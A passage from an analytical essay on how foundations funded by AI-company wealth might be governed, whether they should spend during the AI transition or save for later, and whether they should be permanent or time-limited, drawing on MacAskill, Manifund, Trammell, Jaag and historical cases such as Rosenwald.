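One safeguard is to have so many foundations that none can decide much alone. According to McKey, more than 100,000 American private foundations held over $1.2 trillion in 2021. The AI money is much less spread out. Berger thought roughly half of it was associated with the OpenAI Foundation.

Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's share and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by the total gives the effective number of competitors. By this measure, ten foundations of equal size would score 10. If one foundation has half of the money, its share alone adds 0.25 to the total, so the score can't exceed 4, even if Anthropic's donors set up a thousand foundations with the other half.

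Splitting the largest endowment would greatly reduce concentration. If Anthropic's donors divided their half of the combined assets equally among a hundred foundations, moving three-quarters of the OpenAI Foundation's assets into fifteen equal foundations with separate boards would raise the score from about 4 to about 36. Older foundations reduce concentration further at the national level, but one donor could easily dominate a small field such as digital minds.

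Having many foundations helps only if the people running them think differently. Hungary's foundations had purposes as varied as climate protection, history and horse breeding, but one party had set up their boards. No one directs the AI donors, but many of them work for the same company, live near each other and share the same forecasts about AI. A hundred foundations with the same mistaken idea about AI safety could do more damage than one, because each would seem to confirm the others' judgement. Mill's argument for endowments depended on variety, so it gives little support to a foundation that funds what other foundations already fund.

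Choosing the board is harder to get right. If trustees choose their own successors, a government will struggle to capture the foundation, but outsiders will also struggle to correct its mistakes. Letting elected officials choose the trustees can expose the foundation to political pressure. Local authorities appointed most of the governing body of the foundation that owned the Italian bank Monte dei Paschi di Siena. The foundation borrowed to keep the bank under local control and lost most of its fortune when the bank's shares collapsed.

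A mixed board with fixed terms seems safer. Unions, universities, churches and consumer groups could each nominate a few trustees, but none could choose a majority. Ordinary citizens could also take part. In 2024 the Austrian heiress Marlene Engelhorn asked 50 residents, chosen to resemble the population, to give away €25 million of her money, and they divided it among 77 organisations. This would be harder with a permanent endowment, because its staff would always know much more than the latest group of citizens and could steer their choices.

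How a foundation spends its money probably matters even more than who sits on its board. It can pay for a newsroom, a union's legal department or a team of auditors, and let editors, union members and judges decide what happens next. Or it can choose a policy itself, pay for the studies that support it and fund the officials who will carry it out. In the first case, people who do not depend on the foundation have a much better chance of stopping it.

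Conditions on a grant can blur this difference, as they did when the Garland Fund's grant to the NAACP redirected the lawyers' work. A foundation can reduce the danger by giving money without conditions. MacKenzie Scott, whose fortune came from Amazon shares, has given away more than $20 billion, mostly without conditions. Giving a group its own endowment goes further, since even an unconditional grant runs out and leaves the group hoping for another. A legal group with a $200 million endowment could spend $10 million a year at a 5% payout and sue the foundation's founder without worrying about next year's budget.

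The OpenAI Foundation's power to stop the release of a model fits badly with this approach, because its safety committee would make the final decision without having to persuade a judge or a legislature. Somebody should be able to stop a dangerous release, and a charity's committee may well be a better choice than the company's managers. But the committee would be easier to trust with that power if it had to publish its reasons whenever it stopped a release or allowed a disputed one.

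## Would money kept for later do more than money spent during the transition?

Even with a well-chosen board, a foundation is worth endowing only if its money would do more good later than it could have done in the 2020s. To judge this, a donor has to compare what a dollar can do now with what it might grow to buy later. The donor also has to account for the growth of everyone else's money over the same period.

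### How a foundation's relative weight changes

A foundation's wealth share is its assets divided by all private wealth. It roughly measures how much the foundation weighs against other rich people and organisations. If the foundation earns a return r in a year and pays out p, while total private wealth grows by g, its share changes by the factor

(1 + r − p) / (1 + g).

Rates are written as fractions, so 7% is 0.07. r and g must either both include inflation or both exclude it. Here are three hypothetical cases, each with a 5% payout.

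| Return | Growth of total wealth | Years | Foundation's assets at the end | Wealth share at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 3% | 30 | 1.8 times the start | About 75% of the start |
| 25% | 30% | 10 | 6.2 times the start | About 45% of the start |
| 40% | 25% | 10 | 20 times the start | About 2.2 times the start |

A foundation's share of total wealth holds steady when its payout rate equals r − g, its investment return minus the growth rate of total wealth. With a 7% return and 3% growth, that rate is 4%, so a private foundation that pays out the legal minimum of 5% slowly loses share even in ordinary times. With a 40% return and 25% growth, a foundation could give away 15% of its assets every year and keep its share. When total wealth grows faster than the foundation's investments, its share shrinks even if it gives nothing away. With a 25% return and 30% growth, it would lose about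 a third of its share in ten years.

A foundation's portfolio could grow more slowly than total wealth if most of the new wealth went to founders and private investors before ordinary funds could buy in. A foundation that sold its AI shares to become independent of one company would face more of this risk, while one that kept them might double its share of total wealth or lose nearly everything.

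### When purchasing power matters and when share does

Suppose a foundation starts with $20 billion and gives away 5% a year, which is $1 billion at first. If it earns 25% a year while total wealth grows 30% a year, then after ten years it would have about $124 billion and give $6.2 billion a year, but its share of total wealth would be less than half what it was at the start.

How much research the foundation can fund depends on its budget divided by the price of research. Human researchers might become more expensive as everyone got richer. If their pay rose fourteenfold, in line with total wealth, the foundation could hire fewer than half as many as it did at the start. But if AI systems could do the same work at a hundredth of today's price, its budget would buy 620 times as much research as at the start, and its smaller share of total wealth would hardly matter.

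In a political contest, the effect of a foundation's money depends on how much its opponents spend. A simple model sets each side's chance of winning equal to its share of total spending. A foundation that spends $1 for every $9 its opponents spend therefore has a 10% chance. If the opponents' spending then grows in line with total wealth, the foundation's chance after ten years falls to just under 5% in the case where its share of that wealth shrinks, and rises to about 19% in the case where its share doubles. This model suits mass advertising better than lawsuits, where extra money soon stops helping.

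### Waiting for the intelligence explosion

The boldest recent case for waiting comes from *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2026 Forethought podcast in which the philosopher Will MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson, who studies how quickly AI might advance, discuss early-stage research. An intelligence explosion is a very rapid increase in AI capability, which many researchers expect once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. MacAskill and Davidson think a donor who expects one could plausibly invest their money and multiply it by 10 to 100 before spending it, because the stock market doesn't seem to have priced one in.

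MacAskill and Davidson also reject the common view that donors must spend everything before artificial general intelligence arrives. Charities grow slowly today partly because good staff are hard to find. AI systems that could fully replace human workers would remove that limit, so a foundation could start a large research programme without hiring thousands of people. Prices would shift as intellectual work became cheap, and donors who adapted faster than governments and large institutions could find what MacAskill and Davidson call "crazy philanthropic bargains".

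Their examples include directing AI researchers towards defence against pandemics, computer security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). Donors could also speed up small academic fields that need no laboratory, such as population ethics. They also worry that only a small elite might have access to superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice. A foundation that paid for unions, courts or poor countries to have equally good advice would act much like a counterweight.

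Multiplying money by ten in five years takes a return of 58% a year, and multiplying it by a hundred takes about 150%. At a hundred times its present value, Anthropic would be worth about three-quarters of American households' current wealth. A single company could be worth that much only in a vastly richer world, so a foundation that earned the hundredfold return would increase its share of the world's wealth by much less than a hundredfold.

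A commenter on a reply to the podcast doubted that such returns were available. If they were that easy to earn, the commenter wrote, everyone who could should start a competitor to Jane Street, a very profitable trading firm. That doesn't follow, since a donor can be right about AI without being good at trading. But investors have already bid AI companies up to enormous values, and anyone who expects another hundredfold rise has to explain what those investors have missed.

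MacAskill and Davidson's argument also gives little support for a foundation meant to last into the 2080s. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives careers advice, MacAskill said he took seriously the idea of human-level AI within three to five years. A donor who shared that view and followed the podcast's advice might hold back until about 2030 and then spend very fast. Most of the money would be spent during the intelligence explosion, the most turbulent part of the AI transition, and little would be left for the settled period afterwards.

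### How much should donors give before 2030?

In a draft that MacAskill showed to several people, he estimated that a large donor might give away about 5% of their current philanthropic budget by the end of 2029. Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* puts the right figure at 30 to 50%. Counting from August 2026, when Manifund replied, MacAskill's figure works out to about 1.5% a year and Manifund's to 10 to 18%. MacAskill's rate is well below the 5% a year that private foundations must distribute, so a donor could follow his advice only by holding the money outside such a foundation, for example as shares not yet given away.

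Manifund's main objection to waiting is that other donors already own AI shares. Suppose a donor can give $1 billion this year and provide half of all the funding, or wait until it has grown to $10 billion. Manifund expects a further $100 billion a year from people who have pledged to give but cannot yet sell their shares. If AI shares rise tenfold, that becomes $1 trillion a year, and the donor's $10 billion is only 1% of it.

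The donor's share falls from 50% to 1% because new donors arrive. The tenfold rise in AI shares doesn't affect this result, because it multiplies the donor's money and the other donors' money equally. Manifund's figure for the new money is high, since Berger's estimate was closer to $40 billion a year, but even that amount would reduce the donor's share to about 2.5%.

A falling share reduces the donor's impact only if each extra dollar does less good as the field's total funding grows. Manifund assumes that impact is proportional to the donor's share, which is roughly right if every doubling of total funding does the same amount of good. Waiting then loses about 98% of the value. If the benefit grew with the square root of total funding, waiting would lose about 60%. Either way, waiting is a poor choice if the new donors fund the same things.

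Donors who own shares in AI companies will probably fund AI safety, where many of them want to give, but they are much less likely to pay for lawsuits against those companies. Manifund's argument is therefore a good reason to give early to causes these donors favor, but it applies less to work they would rather avoid.

Organisations also need time to grow, however much money they are given. Suppose a newsroom can double its budget every two years without its standards slipping. Growing from $5 million a year to $80 million takes four doublings, or eight years. A donor who started in 2032 would not have an $80 million newsroom until 2040, however rich the donor had become. Manifund makes the same point about charities in general, which need time to work out what to do and win the trust of outsiders. Early grants also let donors learn from their mistakes.

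MacAskill accepts much of this. He says the best grants today may be ones that prepare donors to give more, and faster, at the crucial time. Manifund thinks most ordinary good grants already do that. MacAskill also worries that his whole argument might fail if large-scale giving depends on learning from successive real-world attempts, because no amount of AI labour could speed up that process. This seems quite likely to be a problem for institutions that need public trust. An AI system might plan a newsroom's investigations in an afternoon, but readers would still need years of accurate stories before they trusted the newsroom.

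MacAskill suggests that a donor could eventually hand control of a foundation to an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursues what people want. Manifund objects that giving AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. The objection is stronger for a foundation meant to act as a counterweight, because it might have to trust an AI built by a company it is supposed to watch.

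Manifund's example of what money could do now is the 2026 American elections, on which it expected campaigns and their supporters to spend $20 billion. Choosing who governs during an intelligence explosion could matter enormously. But American charities cannot support candidates, so neither the OpenAI Foundation nor a private foundation could use its endowment this way, although a founder who had not yet given the shares away could use them to support candidates.

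Some work cannot wait even a few years. Denkenberger, commenting on the forum version of *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (posted by Carol N, 2026), listed growing crops under simulated nuclear-winter conditions and building pilot factories. Denkenberger expects the risk of nuclear war and pandemics to be much higher close to artificial general intelligence, which would make it dangerous to start such projects then.

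Small donors have less reason to wait than large ones. A person with $50,000 can put all of it into the best project available, whereas someone with $50 billion soon runs out of excellent projects and has to fund weaker ones. Forethought accepts that the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors. *We need unhobbled donors* urges individuals and small grantmakers to give quickly, before large amounts of AI money arrive, so that they can start neglected projects that the largest funders will not.

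### Should the OpenAI Foundation spend tens of billions a year?

In *$1 billion is not enough* (2026), the forum writer David Manheim argues that the OpenAI Foundation should be spending tens of billions of dollars a year whatever happens to AI. If OpenAI keeps growing fast, the foundation can give away much more than 5% and still get richer. If OpenAI transforms the world, the foundation's grants will matter less and less, so it should plan to spend everything within about a decade. If AI shares are a bubble, it should sell them while the price is high.

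The bubble is a good reason for the foundation to sell its shares now, but it doesn't have to spend the proceeds now. It could buy a broad mix of investments and make grants from them for fifty years. The argument from a transformed world also depends on abundance reaching the people who would otherwise need help, which is far from certain if ownership stays concentrated.

Fast growth is the hardest case for Manheim. Michael Townsend, commenting on the post, asked whether charities would rather have $100 today or $10,000 in six years. Manheim replied that at that growth rate, giving away $20 billion a year would cost the foundation only about 13% of an eventual $15 trillion. The true cost would be about 11% ($1.7 trillion) if it gave at the end of each year, or 25% ($3.7 trillion) if it gave at the start. The foundation could clearly afford this, but the $120 billion of early grants would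 need to be exceptionally good to justify giving up that much later money.

Manheim's better answer to Townsend is that if the foundation finds it hard to spend 13% of $150 billion well, it will find it much harder to spend a large part of $15 trillion well. MacAskill and Davidson would say that AI labour solves this problem, so the disagreement is again about whether money or experience limits good giving.

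Tobias Häberli, another commenter, did not think the foundation should therefore spend 5% or more of its assets in its first year, because directing billions of dollars well is very hard. Coefficient Giving directed just over $4 billion between 2014 and mid-2025, and first exceeded $1 billion in a single year in 2025. Häberli suggested a public target of 5% by around 2028. Asterisk describes a similar problem across the new AI philanthropy. Nan Ransohoff estimated in an essay that the coming money could support 100 organisations the size of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and would arrive faster than anyone could absorb it.

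Manheim would avoid the shortage of staff by using existing organisations. GiveWell finds charities that can save a life for around $5,000, and Manheim guesses that it could use perhaps ten times as much money if it accepted a cost of $6,000 per life. At that rate, $10 billion would save nearly 1.7 million lives. Giving cash directly is easier to expand than this. If donors gave all of Berger's $400 billion to the poorest billion people, each would receive $400. An endowment therefore has to do more good than spending that is possible today and already does a great deal of good.

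### The case for waiting for decades

Trammell, who thinks the gains from AI may stay concentrated, made a separate case for patience before the AI boom in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded before COVID-19. Patient philanthropy means investing money for a long time, perhaps more than a century, to do more good with it later.

The heart of the argument is that most people are impatient. Economists often describe the long-run return on investments with the formula

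r = δ + ηc.

Here c is the rate at which people's spending grows, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer, and δ measures how much people prefer a benefit simply because it comes sooner. If investments return 5%, spending grows by 2% a year and η is 1.5, then δ is 2%. For a donor who cares equally about people alive now and people alive later, δ is zero. That donor's dollar earns 5% a year but loses about 3% of its usefulness as people get richer, so waiting gains about 2% a year. After fifty years, the money could do about 2.7 times as much good.

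Poor people might well object that they would rather have the money now. Trammell answers that they too may care less about their descendants than they should, so a donor should be more patient than the recipients would like. This is consistent, but it would allow a foundation to turn away people who are dying today for the sake of people who do not exist yet, and many donors will find that hard to accept.

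Rising costs are a more practical problem. If $5,000 saves a life today, investing it at 5% a year for a century would yield about $660,000, and waiting would save more lives only if saving a life then cost less than that. Rich countries already spend several million dollars to save a life. Waiting would therefore be a mistake if today's poor countries became as rich as the United States, but it could be right if they stayed poor.

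Fast growth from AI makes the difference much larger. If the people a foundation helped became 25% richer every year, with η still at 1.5, each dollar would lose 28% of its usefulness a year, and the foundation would need a 40% return to break even. If the same people had no part in the growth, an extra dollar would be worth as much to them as before, and a foundation earning even 10% would gain by waiting. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when the money is meant for people who don't share in the growth.

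80,000 Hours also asked Trammell whether some donors should be patient while others spend quickly. Such a split seems sensible for donors as a group, but each donor should consider what the rest are doing. Many older foundations already expect to last, and few could spend $10 billion in a year. New donors can therefore add more by giving quickly, or by building endowments in areas where older foundations do little.

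### A break-even test

Patience is not a special policy that only unusual donors adopt. As MacAskill, in *When should an effective altruist donate*, points out, universities and foundations that spend close to 5% of their endowments are in effect assuming that they will use the money at least as well in the future as they would now. A donor can test that assumption directly. Keeping a dollar beats giving it away today if

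G × S × V > 1.

G is the factor by which a dollar grows before the foundation spends it. S is the chance that the fund survives, stays independent and keeps to its mission. V is how much good a later dollar does compared with a dollar given today.

Suppose money grows tenfold and S, the chance that a foundation survives, stays independent and keeps to its mission, is 30%. An 80% chance of surviving, a 60% chance of then staying independent and a 60% chance of then keeping to the mission would give about that figure (29%). On average, each dollar kept would become $3 available to an independent foundation that keeps to its mission. Keeping the dollar would therefore do more good than spending it now if each later dollar does more than a third as much good as a dollar does today.

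The answer changes if rivals' money also grows tenfold and only the foundation's share of spending matters. The growth then cancels out, leaving only the 30% chance. For saving the money to match spending it now, the same share of spending would have to do 3.3 times as much good later as it does today.

The table applies the same test to the returns and growth rates assumed earlier, again with S at 30%. For simplicity, it assumes the foundation makes no grants until the end. The last two columns give the value needed to break even, with today's value set at 1.

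| Assumed case | A dollar kept becomes | Needed if purchasing power matters | Needed if only share matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% return, 3% wealth growth, 30 years | $7.60 | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| 25% return, 30% wealth growth, 10 years | $9.30 | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| 40% return, 25% wealth growth, 10 years | $28.90 | 0.12 | 1.1 |

Waiting looks attractive in all three cases for research that AI could make cheaper. Even if the foundation's investments do extremely well, waiting to spend on political contests makes sense only if a later opportunity is better than today's.

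The test requires multiplying growth by value within each possible future, then averaging the results. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In a boom, the money grows nineteenfold, but so many donors are rich that each dollar does only 5% as much good as today. In a slump, the money doesn't grow and each dollar does as much good as today. Growth times value is about 1 in both futures, so with S at 30%, the test gives about 0.3, and keeping the money does much less good than spending it. Averaging growth and value separately gives tenfold growth and 52.5% as much good per dollar, for a product of 5.25. Multiplying that by S gives about 1.6, which wrongly favors keeping the money.

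AI shares may well pay best in a boom, when other AI donors also have the most to give, and worst in a slump, when money for charities is scarce. Broader investments would have a lower average return but leave the foundation with more money when other funders had run out. For a counterweight, this advantage could partly reverse. If an AI boom made a few companies dominant and left their critics without money, a dollar of independent funding might be worth more in the boom than in the slump.

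A donor should also apply the test to one slice of the money at a time. The first billion dollars given away today might go to excellent projects that later ones are unlikely to match, while the fiftieth billion might go to projects only slightly better than cash transfers. MacAskill and Manifund disagree mainly about how soon that decline begins. MacAskill thought the best current opportunities might absorb hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and Manifund thinks they could absorb much more.

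### When late money could come too late

A foundation that keeps its money for later may lose the chance to influence events if the transition leads to lock-in, where early decisions about power or values become very hard to reverse. A group that controlled the most powerful AI systems might make itself impossible to remove, or a constitution written during the transition might permanently settle who owns the machines. The foundation could then have a thousand times its original wealth and still be unable to change anything important.

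Zvi Mowshowitz criticized MacAskill's advice on these grounds, in a passage a commenter quoted in reply to Carol N. He thinks that by the time a patient donor spends, either humanity will be dead or have lost control, or things will be going well and "the points of highest leverage will be gone". He therefore thinks donors should spend as fast as they can on making the intelligence explosion go well. He also objects that investing in AI could bring the danger sooner, although buying shares from another investor does this much less than giving a company new money.

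Carol N thinks MacAskill starts from a different view of what is at stake. MacAskill believes that if humanity survives, the future could still be anywhere from mediocre to extraordinarily good, and that steering it towards the best outcomes is worth more than preventing extinction. On this view, a donor can reasonably wait until the choices are clearer, but the argument doesn't justify waiting until after they have been made.

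Zvi's list leaves out the future that the argument for lasting endowments depends on, in which humanity survives and prospers, a few companies or governments hold too much power, and people can still challenge them in courts, elections and newspapers. The case for saving money depends heavily on how likely that future is. If the fund grows tenfold and has a 30% chance of staying sound, each later dollar must do a third as much good as a dollar spent today for waiting to break even. If there were also an 80% chance that the important decisions had become irreversible by then, each later dollar would have to do about 1.7 times as much good as a dollar today in the futures where it could still help.

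Tristan Cook, who has worked on a model of when to spend money on AI safety, guesses that capital will most likely be useless after superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so he favours giving faster. His model tracks the money, research and influence of people working on AI risk but leaves out labour, which MacAskill expects to become abundant.

Money kept for later would be nearly worthless if a small group of rulers could never lose office, but it could be unusually valuable if ownership of wealth were locked in while courts and elections still worked. Nobody could then make a new fortune to fund the opposition, so the only independent foundations would be those that already existed. A donor who expected that future would have to set one up before the transition ended, even if most of its work came later.

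An endowment would not need most of the money. If AI donors kept a tenth of Berger's $400 billion, they would have $40 billion. Even if it earned only enough to cover a 5% payout, that fund would provide $2 billion a year, enough for forty newsrooms the size of ProPublica. The donors could spend the other $360 billion while the decisions that might become permanent were still open.

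## Should a foundation be bound to last, bound to close, or left free to decide?

A donor who saves some money for later still has to decide who may close the foundation, and when. The charter can forbid later boards from closing it, require them to close it by a set date, or let them decide. In *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment* (2026), Christian Jaag, an economist employed partly by a foundation in Zurich, works out mathematically when it helps to restrict the board's choice.

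### Why freedom to close is the starting point

Freedom to close is never worse than a promise to last if later trustees want exactly what the founder wanted and can see how things have turned out, and if the choice of rule doesn't change how anyone behaves. Trustees who are free to close can keep the foundation open whenever that does good and shut it when it has become a waste of money.

Jaag shows that a founder need not make a foundation permanent even if permanence might justify a bigger early investment, for example in a specialised team, because the founder can make the same investment and still leave the trustees free to close. For example, if running the foundation in bad conditions would lose 0.5 units of public benefit without the team, and the team adds 0.6, the trustees will keep it open for a net gain of 0.1. If the team adds only 0.3, they will close it and avoid a net loss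 of 0.2.

### How a promise to last can help

The answer can change when the foundation depends on other people to do the early work. A legal team that investigates AI companies might need ten years to win the trust of sources and judges. No contract can secure that effort, because nobody can prove in court how hard a person tried. Staff who expect the board to close the foundation may decide the effort isn't worth it.

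In Jaag's model, a manager first decides how much effort to put into building the foundation's capacity. Conditions then turn out good or bad. The board shares the founder's aims and sees the conditions, but it cannot see the effort. If it is free to close, it stays open in good conditions and closes in bad ones. The advantage of permanence over freedom is

(1 − p)[z + (1 + p)(α − α²/2)η²/c].

Here p is the probability of good conditions, and z, which is negative, is the value of running the foundation in bad conditions before counting what the staff have built. Each unit of effort adds η to the foundation's value for as long as it stays open. The manager receives a fraction α of that value, perhaps as reputation or satisfaction, and c measures how quickly extra effort becomes burdensome.

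Take α = 0.4, η = c = 1 and a loss of 0.5 in bad conditions.

| | Good conditions 90% likely | Good conditions 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Effort if the foundation must last | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Effort if the board may close it | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Extra value from the staff's work under permanence, after its cost | 0.061 | 0.240 |
| Expected loss from staying open in bad conditions | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| Advantage of permanence | 0.011 | −0.010 |

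With these numbers, permanence is better whenever good conditions are more than about 56% likely. If the foundation were worth 1 in good conditions before counting the staff's work, permanence would raise its expected value by less than 1% even when good conditions were 90% likely. A donor who saw only a one in three chance that a counterweight would still be worth running would lose about 0.05 on the same scale by insisting on permanence.

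The result also depends on the board being unable to see how hard the staff have worked. If it could, the manager would raise effort to 0.5, just enough to persuade the board to stay open in bad conditions. Freedom to close would then do better than permanence by about 0.055 in the 90% case. Jaag proves that permanence can still be better when effort is visible, for example if good conditions are very likely and the manager receives only a small part of the benefit. Real boards can see some of the staff's effort but not all of it. They can count the cases a legal team has won, but they may not know how many officials trust it enough to call.

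### How an end date can help

Trustees may also keep a foundation open because they enjoy the status and the staff need their jobs. For example, trustees who would give up $3 million to keep their positions will vote for another year of operation even if it would do $2 million of harm overall. *Limited Life Foundations* (Ostrower 2009) describes a trustee who wanted to close a foundation before it drifted from its donor's wishes. Colleagues who had never known the donor voted the idea down, and the trustee suspected that they liked the prestige of sitting on the board.

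An end date takes this decision away from them. To see how a founder might choose one, suppose the foundation's work is worth 1 in its first year and 0.1 less each year after, reaching zero in year 11, before counting the capacity that staff have built. Suppose also that a fifth of that capacity is lost each year, and that a benefit next year counts for 95% as much as one this year. With the other numbers as before, the best closing date in Jaag's model is the end of year 12, because the capacity staff built earlier still justifies a twelfth year.

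However, the founder has to predict the decline. If the value fell by only 0.05 a year, the foundation would still be worth at least 0.45 in its final year.

A closing date does not have to discourage staff, provided that the foundation is certain to stay open until then. It follows from Jaag's equations that a guaranteed life of T years brings out this fraction of the effort that permanence would:

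1 − (βq)^T.

β is the weight on a benefit next year compared with this year, and q is the fraction of the staff's contribution that survives from one year to the next. At β = 0.95 and q = 0.8, a guaranteed twenty years brings out more than 99% of the effort. If only 2% of the contribution wore away each year, twenty years would still bring out about 76%. So a founder who mainly wants to reassure early staff can usually do it with a long guaranteed term.

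Jaag's model leaves out most of the dangers that threaten an endowment of AI shares. In the model, nobody confiscates the money and the investments never run out. The model assumes the founder knows the odds of good and bad conditions, which nobody knows for the AI transition. It also assumes that what the founder wants is good for the public, so it cannot be used to weigh the democratic objection to large foundations. A promise to last changes behaviour only if staff believe it. Many American foundations are corporations whose boards can usually amend their own rules, so a founder would need an outside body with the power to object to make the promise credible.

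The transition also makes a board's freedom to decide more valuable in one way, because trustees in 2040 will know a great deal about AI that a founder writing a charter in 2027 can only guess. Jaag notes that better information about future conditions favours a board that can act on it, as long as a binding rule doesn't change how people behave.

### A lasting foundation can still spend quickly

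People often assume that a permanent foundation must spend slowly. Jaag separates four decisions that this assumption runs together:

- whether the institution must close, must continue or may choose
- how much it pays out each year
- whether it has to preserve its original capital
- how long its individual grants last

The difference is large in practice. Suppose three foundations each start with $10 billion and earn 5% a year after inflation.

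| Rule | Grants in the first 8 years | Assets left after 8 years | Yearly grants in year 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, pays out 5% | $4.0 billion | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Closes after 20 years, with equal spending each year | $6.4 billion | $7.1 billion | None |
| Permanent, pays out 20% for 8 years and then 5% | $9.7 billion | $2.7 billion | About $136 million |

A permanent foundation spends the most during the first eight years. It can do this because its charter protects the institution but lets it spend the original $10 billion.

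Long grants can also replace a long-lived funder. If a newsroom needs ten years of support to build an investigations team, a binding ten-year grant protects it whether or not the foundation plans to exist in year 50. Jaag points out that a permanent foundation doesn't guarantee the newsroom any funding after the grant ends, because the board may prefer to fund someone else.

Few large foundations use this freedom. *Biggest foundations barely donate enough to charity* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the biggest private foundations in the United States barely exceed the 5% minimum. The Marguerite Casey Foundation in Seattle, which supports community organising, is an exception. It drew on its endowment to give $130 million in 2025, when many nonprofits were losing federal money, and now plans to give at least $500 million over the next decade (Pollard, 2026, *Marguerite Casey Foundation plans to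 give at least $50M annually*). Its president, Carmen Rojas, told Pollard that the foundation could give more "and exist for a long time". It is too early to know whether she is right, but the foundation didn't have to choose a closing date to respond to an emergency. The MacArthur Foundation raised its payout rate in 2025 and plans to give more through 2028 while keeping its permanent form (MacArthur Foundation, 2026, *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028*).

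A closing date doesn't guarantee quick spending either. One foundation with an end date told Ostrower that it generally paid out only a little over 5%, because its board was waiting to see how its field developed.

### Rosenwald's case against permanence

Julius Rosenwald, who ran the retailer Sears, Roebuck, made the best-known argument for closing. The Rosenwald Fund, which he set up in 1917, helped build thousands of schools for Black children in the American South. In April 1928 he gave the fund more shares and told its trustees to spend everything within 25 years of his death.

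He had learned from serving on boards that trustees like to conserve capital and even add to it, and that old organisations become bureaucratic. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Julius Rosenwald's Crusade*, adapted from a biography by his grandson Peter Ascoli, recounts some of his examples of money that had outlived its purpose. One was a fund Bryan Mullanphy had left to help travellers stranded in St Louis on their way west by covered wagon. After the railways came, the money sat unused because the terms of the gift allowed no other use.

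JTA's *J. D. B. News Letter* (1929) reprints Rosenwald's two objections in principle to perpetual endowments. He thought storing money for people centuries away showed a lack of confidence in them, and he expected them to be as humane and able as his own generation. He also did not want the fortunes of his day to influence the nation's affairs 500 or 1,000 years later.

A. Lawrence Lowell, the president of Harvard, replied that he was less sure future generations would be so generous. For the AI transition, the more serious doubt is whether they would have the money. Rosenwald grew up in an economy that kept producing new millionaires, and he was one of them. If AI stopped new fortunes from forming, people in 2080 could be as humane as he expected and still own too little to fund their own institutions. But a lasting concentration of wealth would also strengthen Rosenwald's other objection,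 because fortunes made in the 2020s would already have too much influence over the 2080s, and permanent foundations would add to it.

Rosenwald did not want trustees to rush. He suggested letting them spend up to 5 or 10% of the capital in any year, on top of the income, if they found a good use for it. He died in 1932, and the fund closed in 1948, nine years before his deadline.

Only a minority of founders have followed him. Of the 850 American foundations with paid staff in Ostrower's 2003 survey, about 8% planned to close. The practice may be spreading, but the Johnson Center's *Limited-Life Philanthropy* bases that impression on headlines and says that broad research is still limited.

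### Does an end date prevent mission drift?

In Ostrower's survey, among foundations whose donors had died, 91% of those planning to close said following the donor's wishes was very important, compared with 65% of permanent ones. The gap remained after she controlled for the foundations' age and size. When the donor was still alive, the two groups gave similar answers.

This fits the idea that permanent foundations drift once their founders have gone, but it isn't strong evidence. Only 70 foundations in the survey planned to close, and about half of those had living donors, so the 91% comes from roughly 35 foundations. Founders who care most about control may also be more likely to choose an end date and pick loyal trustees. And the survey recorded what foundations said about the donor's wishes, and describing those wishes correctly is easier than carrying them out.

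A foundation with a set end date may still not close on time. Ostrower interviewed leaders at a few foundations where trustees had looked for ways around the date. One argued that the family could obey the donor's instruction by closing the foundation and moving its assets to a new one under the family's control. Trustees elsewhere worried about their grantees and looked for a legal way to avoid closing, but found none. Another foundation made no plans for closing, ran short of time and got legal approval for a later date.

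Closing has drawbacks for grantees too. Some of Ostrower's interviewees worked in cities with few other foundations and feared that small charities would find no other funder. Planning to close can also lead a foundation to favour large, established institutions, because they can absorb a big final gift. If a foundation serving as a counterweight closed just as other independent funding ran out, both problems would arise.

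Loh and Buteau (2017), in *A Date Certain*, interviewed leaders of eleven foundations that had chosen to close. Most gave greater impact as the main reason, and many felt more focused once they had a deadline. The Fund for Democratic Communities in North Carolina thought it foolish to release 5% a year during what it saw as an ecological, social and economic crisis. Donors who expect AI to transform society within a decade could make a similar argument. But leaders who have already committed to closing are likely to favor it. In the larger survey, foundations planning to close were not significantly more likely than permanent ones to rate themselves excellent at getting more impact from their resources.

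Both studies found that foundations had difficulty keeping staff as they approached closure. They tried retention bonuses, retraining and generous severance pay. This difficulty lends some support to Jaag's assumption that staff care how long an institution will last. However, it arose mostly in the final years, and his argument for permanence concerns the first ones.

Following the founder's wishes can also be the wrong goal. Will MacAskill gave a mild example on Conversations with Tyler: a charity for poor Scots in London made sense four hundred years ago, but makes less sense now that London is richer than much of Scotland. He concluded that founders should choose aims flexible enough to survive such changes. "Help people challenge whoever holds the most power over them" would stay relevant longer than "sue AI companies", since governments or private armies might be the greater danger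 by 2080. But the broader wording would also give a timid board more excuses to do something safer.

### Four designs for an AI endowment

A foundation could keep a small permanent core and spend a large budget early, as in the third row of the table above. One of Ostrower's interviewees chose something similar, spending part of her foundation's money and keeping the rest permanently, and found that she gave more because she no longer felt forced to. A core of $2.7 billion could fund several long lawsuits and a couple of large newsrooms every year.

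The board might treat every year of the transition as an emergency and spend the core of the endowment as well. A required minimum level of assets would prevent that spending. Jaag treats such a floor as a separate restriction that needs its own justification, and a counterweight has that justification if nobody could raise the money again after the transition. But a rigid floor could also stop the foundation from spending $2.7 billion even while a government was abolishing elections. The charter could therefore let the board go below the floor, but only if an outside body agreed.

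**Closure unless renewed.** Every fifteen years, a foundation could have to close unless someone decided to renew it. If the trustees decide, a board that wants to keep its seats will renew the foundation, so the decision has to belong to people who gain nothing from it. Finding such people is the same problem for a founder as choosing an independent board. Even if they decide, each review adds a risk of closure. A foundation that opened in 2026 would face three reviews before 2080, and if it had an 80% chance of passing each, it would have about an even chance of passing all three.

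Renewal could also make a foundation cautious when it should act. Two years before a review, trustees might drop a lawsuit that had angered the reviewers' friends, and a hostile government would know whom to pressure. Long intervals between reviews reduce this problem, as does requiring reviewers to publish their reasons.

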